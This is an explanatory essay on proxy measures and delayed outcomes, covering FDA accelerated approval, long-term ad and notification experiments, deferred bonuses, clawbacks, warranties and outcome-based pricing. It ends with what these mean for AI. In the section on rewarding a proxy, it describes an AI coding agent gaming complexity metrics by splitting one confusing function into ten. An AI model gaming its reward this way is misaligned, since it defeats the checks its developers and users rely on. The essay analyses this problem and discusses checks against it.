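Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to drugs for serious conditions based on an early measure, such as whether tumours shrink. The company must then run further trials to confirm that the drug helps patients.

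*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 approvals granted between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, only 43 per cent had shown a clinical benefit, according to the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024). RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, ten had been withdrawn and seven were still pending. Of the 29 conversions, 14 were for drugs that had improved survival, and half of those 14 had also improved quality of life.

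The 43 per cent represents 20 approvals, and the share rises to 51 per cent if we leave out the seven without a final decision. OncLive notes that the researchers relied on published data and may have overestimated the benefit. Regular approval is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that more than half of accelerated approvals used a proxy again in the confirmatory trial.

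The final decision on an approval also takes years. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* covers 166 approvals from 1992 to 2022 and reports a median of 3.1 years to full approval and 3.8 years to withdrawal.

Naci and colleagues estimated what patients gained from early access to drugs. About 179,000 people on Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, received drugs for 90 uses during early access. Only 45 per cent of them received a drug for a use that was shown to lengthen life. Early access still added an estimated 76,000 years of life, at an extra cost of $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. Three of the 90 uses accounted for 68 per cent of the gain.

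A proxy that is wrong about half the time may therefore still be worth using if a few of its successes are very large and patients would die waiting for better evidence. These figures cover only drugs that did well on the early measure, so they can't show how many useful drugs the FDA or the companies rejected because tumours didn't shrink enough.

### Fewer advertisements and fewer notifications

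Early and late effects can also differ because people change their habits. Google earns more on the day it shows more search advertisements, but users who keep seeing poor ones learn to ignore them. If showing 10 per cent more advertisements eventually led users to click on each one 12 per cent less often, total clicks would fall by about 3 per cent (1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968).

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured this learning. Running a test for months mixes the learning with the immediate effect of the extra advertisements, which varies with the season and with other changes to the system. So the researchers showed one group more advertisements than another for a long time, then showed both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what users had learned earlier.

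That method produces a result only after the treatment ends. To track how users' habits changed during the treatment, Google also picked a new group of users each day to see the extra advertisements for that day only. Comparing this group with users who had seen the extra advertisements for months isolated the change in habits, because both groups saw the extra advertisements that day.

Users' willingness to click gradually rose or fell towards a new level, depending on the quality of the advertisements. Google then used early measures of quality to forecast the long-term effect, and cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business, and call the idea that "more ads equals more money" misguided in the long run.

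*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case at Facebook. In an experiment, the company sent some users only the notifications relevant to them. These users spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they spent more than the control group. A two-week test would have favoured sending more notifications.

Facebook also found the reverse pattern when it removed some quality checks from its ranking of posts, including one against clickbait. Activity was higher after a month but lower after two years.

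Such reversals may be rare. Sigerson and colleagues based their paper on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of the experts didn't consider reversals a common problem, and they thought published examples exaggerate it because reversals make interesting stories. The exceptions they named were changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games and some pricing experiments.

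But Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence, partly because long experiments are expensive. Companies also tend to stop tests that start badly, so a test of a change like Facebook's, which looked harmful at first and good later, would often end before anyone saw the reversal.

### When someone is rewarded for raising the proxy

All these methods learn how a proxy and an outcome moved together in the past. Once a person or an AI model is rewarded for raising the proxy, the proxy may start to move for different reasons. In one workshop participant's example, a company finds that users who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60. If the company then sends everyone a notification on day seven, more people will visit that day, but they may be no more likely to stay.

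Suppose nine in ten of a company's past changes improved its recommendations, and each extra visit these produced in the first week led to half an extra visit later. The other tenth sent more notifications, and each extra early visit they produced cost 0.2 of a later one. If all the changes had equally large early effects, the old data show an average gain of

(0.9 × 0.5) − (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.43

later visits for each early one. A team rewarded for early visits will look for the cheapest way to get them, which is to send notifications. For every 100 extra early visits, the company will then expect 43 more later visits and get 20 fewer.

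The forecast was fairly accurate while notifications were rare, but the reward made them common. Training reinforces whatever increased the reward, so this can happen without the AI model intending any deception. For instance, a coding agent rewarded for low scores on static complexity metrics could split one confusing function into ten confusing pieces.

Adding more early measures makes such shortcuts harder to find but doesn't remove them. It can still help in ordinary use. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to decide which customers to target, and the index's estimates soon matched the effect on 18 months of revenue. Choosing customers directly by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the company's existing policy.

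### What regular checks can repair

A company can keep a few experiments running until the real outcome arrives and compare the results with its forecasts. In the notification example, the company would learn after 60 days that early visits had become a bad sign, and it could then change their weight or stop rewarding them. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that even a few long experiments are immensely valuable for this purpose and that nothing else can replace them.

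Old experiments can also help choose between proxies. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes how Netflix used 123 past tests to compare its existing proxy with a new one. For each proxy, Netflix estimated how much its main long-term measure would have gained if the company had used that proxy to decide what to launch. Netflix then adopted the new proxy.

Across many small experiments, chance can make early and late effects seem related even when none of the tested changes did anything. If one group happens to get a few more enthusiastic users, it will have more visits both early and late. One remedy is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves and compare the early effect in one half with the late effect in the other.

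A company that wants to estimate all the index's weights from experiments alone needs at least as many long experiments as the index has early measures. The experiments must also resemble the changes the company plans to make, since an index that works for notifications may fail for ranking posts.

Checks can't undo harm that happens before they finish. Suppose a developer starts a one-year check of its AI system every three months. If the system learns a harmful way to raise the proxy just after one check begins, the first check to include it will finish 15 months later, when the developer may already have replaced the model.

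## How do warranties, clawbacks and deferred pay deal with late quality?

A homeowner can't tell on delivery whether a new roof will last, and early signs may not settle the question, but she can make the price depend on what happens later. She can hold back some of the money until the roof has survived several winters (deferred pay), pay now and keep the right to take some back (a clawback), or have the roofer promise free repairs (a warranty). These arrangements give the roofer a reason to work carefully now, because the roofer can foresee losing pay or making free repairs if the roof leaks, though they don't reveal the roof's quality any sooner.

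### How long to hold the money back

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp worked out when an employer should pay. Waiting gives the employer better evidence of the work's quality, so a smaller reward is enough to discourage careless work. But workers usually discount future money more heavily than employers do, so each year of delay makes the reward more expensive to provide.

For a roof that either leaks or doesn't, they measure the evidence at time t by

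I(t) = 1 − (chance that a careless roof is still dry) / (chance that a careful roof is still dry)

This starts at 0 and approaches 1 as a dry roof becomes near-proof of careful work. If careful work costs the roofer Δk more in effort, the bonus must be worth Δk/I(t) to her today. The cost to the homeowner is

(Δk / I(t)) × e^(Δr × t)

where Δr is the gap between the rates at which the roofer and the homeowner discount future money.

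Suppose careful work costs the roofer an extra $5,000 in effort. Carefully built roofs fail at a rate of 2 per cent a year and carelessly built ones at 12 per cent. The roofer discounts future money at 8 per cent a year and the homeowner at 3 per cent, so Δr is 5 per cent. The homeowner pays for materials separately and pays the bonus only if the roof is still dry.

| Wait | Careful roofs still dry | Careless roofs still dry | Bonus needed | Expected cost in today's money |
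|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 98% | 89% | $58,100 | $55,200 |
| 5 years | 90% | 55% | $21,000 | $16,300 |
| 11 years | 80% | 27% | $22,500 | $13,000 |
| 20 years | 67% | 9% | $42,700 | $15,700 |

After one year, nearly all roofs are dry, so only a huge bonus would make the extra effort worthwhile. After 20 years the evidence is excellent, but the roofer cares little about money so far away. With constant failure rates, the cheapest wait is

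T = ln(1 + δ/Δr) / δ

where δ is the difference between the two failure rates. Here it comes to 11 years. The bonus is then worth only $7,500 to the roofer and costs the homeowner $13,000, and the difference is the price of the roofer's impatience.

Slower evidence justifies a longer wait, but never one longer than 1/Δr, which is 20 years here, however small the difference in failure rates. If the rates differed by 1 percentage point instead of 10, the best wait would be about 18 years and the cost would be nearly $75,000. The homeowner would probably give up and accept the risk of careless work.

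The calculation assumes that the roofer will take the job anyway. If she has better offers, the homeowner must offer a package worth more to her, and can then provide the same incentive with weaker evidence. A package worth $10,000 requires a wait of only seven years.

Better offers can also make two payment dates cheaper than one. Suppose the only useful evidence comes from an inspection after ten years, which a carelessly built roof is a fifth as likely to pass as a carefully built one. A package worth $10,000 to the roofer would cost the homeowner about $16,500 if it were all paid after the inspection. Paying $3,750 on delivery and making the rest depend on the inspection would lower her cost to about $14,100. The late payment gives the roofer enough reason to do the job well, and the early one brings the total up to what she needs to take it. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp prove that two dates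 are always enough if neither side minds risk.

Most roofers are risk-averse, and under the 11-year contract a fifth of the careful ones get nothing because of bad luck. For a risk-averse worker, the best contract in the model spreads pay over more dates and outcomes, and requires stronger evidence of good work for later payments. The model also assumes that the homeowner will keep her promise, which a roofer waiting 11 years might reasonably doubt.

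### Why compulsory deferral can backfire

After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators made banks defer bonuses because risky decisions can take years to go wrong. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022), in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, ask how shareholders would respond. In their model, shareholders expect the government to rescue a failing bank, so they want managers to take less care than society would like. A deferral rule doesn't change what shareholders want, and they can still change the size of the bonus or move pay into salary.

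The rule makes managers' care more expensive for shareholders, much as a tax would. Whether shareholders pay for more care or less depends on which level of care becomes relatively more expensive.

Suppose a bank can get moderate care from its managers with bonuses that cost $400,000, or high care with bonuses that cost $1 million. High care is worth an extra $700,000 to shareholders, so they choose it. A regulator then delays all bonuses by five years, but the delay reveals almost nothing new about how careful the managers were. If managers discount future pay by 5 percentage points a year more than the bank does, both packages become 28 per cent more expensive. High care now costs about $770,000 more than moderate care, so shareholders switch to moderate care.

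Hoffmann and colleagues find that very strict deferral rules always reduce care in their model, because more care requires larger bonuses, which cost more to delay. Moderate rules increase care if managers have good offers elsewhere. Those offers fix how much the package must be worth, so a bank that wants more care must tie pay to later evidence anyway. A moderate rule then raises the cost of inducing low care but not high care. Without such offers, the effect of a moderate rule depends on whether waiting longer is more informative about high care than about low care.

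Compulsory bonus clawbacks add little in this model, because a bank that has to wait four years to pay a bonus will already make it depend on the bank surviving that long. When managers have good outside offers, the bank can also replace some of the bonus with salary, which the clawback doesn't cover. Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that a clawback would have to cover salary too.

Deferral is more likely to work in an earlier model by Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (2015), in which a banker both wins deals and checks them. A bank may pay immediate bonuses just for winning deals. If a regulator forces it to delay those bonuses, the bank may as well make them depend on how the deals turn out, which rewards careful checking. Deferral is therefore most promising where banks push hard for new business, and more likely to backfire where a bank already bears most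 of the losses from its bad deals.

### Bankers' bonuses in Britain

Britain had some of the longest deferral periods. The Bank of England's *Bonus regulation* describes rules from 2016 that deferred some bonuses for up to seven years. Banks could reduce a bonus before paying it (regulators call this malus) or claw it back afterwards, for up to ten years in all.

In October 2025 the regulators cut the minimum deferral period to four years for everyone covered by the rule. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025), the most senior bankers previously waited up to eight years for their full bonus, including a period when they couldn't sell shares they had received. They can now receive part of the deferred money from the first year instead of the third.

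The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) reports that, in recent years, banks discovered 70 per cent of the bad outcomes of risk-taking within four years of the decision, but less than half within three. These figures may overstate how quickly problems are discovered, because they exclude those still hidden.

Under the new rules, a bank must defer 40 per cent of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60 per cent of the rest. For a £1 million bonus, it must hold back £468,000, compared with £600,000 before. If it pays this in four equal yearly instalments, it will have only £117,000 left after the third, when more than half of the bad outcomes have yet to be discovered.

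The regulators argue that other powers make up for this. They expect banks to freeze payments during an investigation, and banks can also reduce a banker's other bonuses or claw back those already paid. Shorter delays may also encourage banks to pay more in bonuses and less in salary, which would leave more of a banker's income at risk.

Evidence on whether deferral reduces risk-taking is thin. Sakalauskaite and Harris (2022), on the Bank of England's staff blog, report that some pay rules were associated with lower bank risk when they came in. They studied pay at six large British banks from 2014 to 2019, and Fortune (2022) quotes their finding of "some evidence" that deferral increased bankers' total pay. One would expect this if bankers want compensation for waiting. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Removing Limits on Bankers’ Incentive Pay Affects Bank Risk and Value* (2025) says that no empirical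 evidence shows pay restrictions to be necessary or sufficient for limiting bank risk.

A laboratory experiment gives some support to malus. Guerdon Associates' *Does malus for executive pay and risk management work?* describes a test with 392 master's students at the London School of Economics, whose pay depended on their investment returns. The students took excessive risks when they shared in gains but not in losses, and malus reduced this risk-taking. High minimum earnings targets could undo the benefit. The students saw their results within the experiment, so it tested the effect of the penalty more than the effect of a long delay.

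### Taking the money back

A clawback works like deferred pay if the worker can't spend the payment until the employer's right to reclaim it expires. In practice, most workers can spend the money before then, so an employer who wants it back has to recover it from them.

Since 2023, US stock exchanges have had to require listed companies to have clawback policies. *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* (2022), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets out the rule, known as Rule 10D-1. A company that has to correct a material error in its accounts must recover any excess bonus that executives received in the previous three financial years. If an executive got a $1 million bonus based on reported profits, and the corrected profits would have earned her $700,000, she owes $300,000, even if the error wasn't her fault.

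This rule corrects an early measure and doesn't wait for the delayed outcome. An executive who buys a rival for twice its worth can keep her bonus if the accounts reported the purchase correctly, even if the debt ruins the company eight years later. But the rule avoids most arguments about blame, because the company only has to recalculate the bonus.

Recoveries so far have been small. *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (Ervine, 2026) summarises pay consultant Mark Borges's survey of 118 companies that had reported whether they needed to recover pay. Nineteen needed to, and they had recovered $9.8 million in total. The median recovery was $193,000 and the largest was $3.8 million. One company waived repayment because it couldn't contact its former executives.

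These figures don't show whether the rule deters bad accounting, since a perfect deterrent would produce no recoveries. Ervine's *Clawbacks* (2026) reports that 142 companies flagged the correction of an error in the first half of 2026, compared with 206 in the first half of 2024. The drop is consistent with deterrence, but the 2024 figure was probably unusually high because many companies had to have their accounts audited again. Corrections and recoveries may soon be harder to count. Akin's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026) says the SEC has proposed removing the checkboxes for corrections and recovery analyses from annual reports, though companies would still have to recover the money.

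Private-equity funds use clawbacks that depend on later results. These funds buy companies and sell them years later, and the managers commonly take a fifth of the profits. Suppose a fund makes $50 million on its first sale and the managers take $10 million. Five years later, the fund sells its only other company at a $30 million loss. The fund has made $20 million overall, so the managers' share should have been $4 million, and they owe the investors $6 million.

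By the time a clawback is due, some managers may have left, and all will have paid tax on the money. Investors therefore often ask for personal guarantees or have part of the managers' profits held in a separate account. The clawback divides the final profit correctly but doesn't show whether that profit came from skill, and establishing that could take longer than a career.

### Warranties and the ten-year builder

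A warranty can help buyers judge quality on the day they buy, because it costs more to offer on a bad product than on a good one. Suppose a good boiler has a 2 per cent chance of failing within five years and a bad one has a 20 per cent chance. Promising a free $2,000 replacement for such failures costs the good maker an average of $40 a boiler and the bad maker $400. If buyers will pay $200 more for a boiler with this warranty, the good maker gains $160 a boiler by offering it and the bad maker loses $200.

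The economist Michael Spence developed this signalling argument in 1977. It explains why a warranty can be more convincing than an advertisement for the "most soothing" stomach remedy, since the advertisement costs the makers of good and bad remedies the same. Sanford Grossman extended the argument in 1981. If the makers of the best boilers offer full warranties, buyers will expect less of any boiler without one. The makers of the next-best boilers then have to offer warranties too, and so on until only the worst boilers are sold without one.

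Warranties rarely cover every failure, partly because buyers affect how long products last. An owner who will get a free replacement if the boiler fails has less reason to pay for servicing. Makers therefore exclude unserviced boilers, and when a boiler fails, the owner and maker may disagree about whether neglect or a manufacturing fault was the cause. Makers also limit warranties to a few years, so faults that take longer to appear aren't covered.

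A long warranty also protects the buyer only if the company can still pay when a defect appears. French law deals with this in construction by requiring insurance for the builder's liability. For ten years after the owner accepts a building, the builder is liable for defects that threaten its solidity or make it unfit for use. The owner doesn't have to prove that the builder was careless, but the builder can escape liability by showing that something outside their control caused the damage.

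Builders must insure against these claims. The owner must also take out separate insurance, and that insurer pays for the repairs first and then recovers the money from the builder's insurer. A family with a cracked wall therefore doesn't have to wait while the architect and the bricklayer blame each other, and can get the wall repaired even if both have gone out of business.

Insurance weakens the builder's incentive to build well, because the insurer pays for most of his mistakes. Insurers can restore some of that incentive by charging more to builders with a history of claims, or by inspecting work before plaster covers it. Under this law, neither the insurer nor the builder has any reason to worry about a fault that appears in year 12.

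### Paying for results

A buyer can also agree in advance on a price for each result. Under its access model for cell and gene therapies, the US agency that runs Medicare negotiates with manufacturers for the state programmes that insure people on low incomes. The manufacturers' payments depend partly on how patients do. The model began with treatments for sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder.

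Suppose a treatment costs $2 million and the manufacturer refunds $1.2 million if the patient's attacks of pain return within a set period. A manufacturer that expects the treatment to work for 95 per cent of patients expects to keep an average of $1.94 million per patient. If it expects the treatment to work for only 60 per cent, that average falls to $1.52 million. Offering the refund is therefore cheaper for a manufacturer with a better treatment, as with the boiler.

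Sickle cell disease suits such contracts because doctors can compare a patient's attacks before and after a single treatment. But buyers hope for a lifelong cure, and no manufacturer is likely to let its price depend on results for 50 years. Patients also move between states and insurers, so someone has to track them and decide who gets the refund.

Retroactive funding goes further by setting no price until the work's value is known. Optimism, a cryptocurrency network, has used it to reward people who had already built free software and other public goods. Supporters argue that it is easier to agree on what was useful than on what will be. Voters have to guess much less than reviewers of research proposals do, but they may still reward popular projects over important ones.

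The developers also need income until the reward arrives. Investors could support them in exchange for a share of any future reward, but would want a high return for a long and uncertain wait. Some developers might die before the reward arrives, as Karl Pearson died decades before citations of his 1901 paper surged.

### Which of these work for AI?

Sellers of AI agents have begun to use similar contracts, although some base the price on an immediate evaluation of the work. By 2025 the software company Intercom was charging for each conversation that its customer-service agent, Fin, resolved. A conversation counts as resolved if the customer says that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help. A conversation can therefore count as resolved even if Fin gave the customer wrong advice about a refund.

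Insurance has a similar weakness. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London introduced cover for companies facing claims over an AI tool's mistakes. The policy pays out only if the tool performs worse than it did at an initial assessment. It therefore covers deterioration, but may not cover a fault that the assessment missed.

The table compares how the main devices cope when something goes wrong.

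| Device | The seller runs out of money | The cause is unclear | The outcome takes decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred pay | The buyer still has the money | The buyer can refuse to pay, perhaps unfairly | The seller demands far more or refuses the job |
| Clawback | The buyer may recover nothing | The seller keeps the money during the dispute | The people who owe it may have left or died |
| Warranty | The promise is worthless without insurance | The seller may blame misuse | It usually expires first |
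| Compulsory insurance | The insurer pays | The insurer can pay first and argue later | Cover usually expires first |
| Payment by results | The buyer may lose any refund | Both sides need a fair comparison | Somebody has to finance the seller |

Warranties, insurance and payment by results can all apply to an AI developer, because a company can foresee a bill and spend money to avoid it. It might test more thoroughly or pay for better early proxies. Deferred fees can work too, but a start-up short of cash may be very impatient. A discount rate 20 percentage points above the homeowner's would cut the roofer's best wait from 11 years to four and raise the cost from $13,000 to nearly $34,000.

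Deferred bonuses and personal clawbacks rely on a worker who wants future income. A roofer works carefully because she expects a bonus, even if she has never received one. A developer can use these incentives for its managers and engineers, but not for the model. Ordinary training changes a model through rewards it has already received, so a refund five years from now doesn't affect its training today unless the developer turns the prospect of that refund into a reward. To do that, the developer needs an early proxy or a simulation, both of which are prone to error.

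AI also makes insolvency more likely, because one model can repeat the same mistake for every customer. Suppose 10,000 clients each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $100,000 through bad advice. The expected loss is $10 million. If the mistakes are independent, total losses will almost never exceed $13 million, and an insurer can set aside that much. If all the clients use one model that is either right for everyone or wrong for everyone, there is a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 billion. The insurer could cap its total payments for any one model, but a mistake that harmed many clients could then exceed the cap and leave them only partly compensated.
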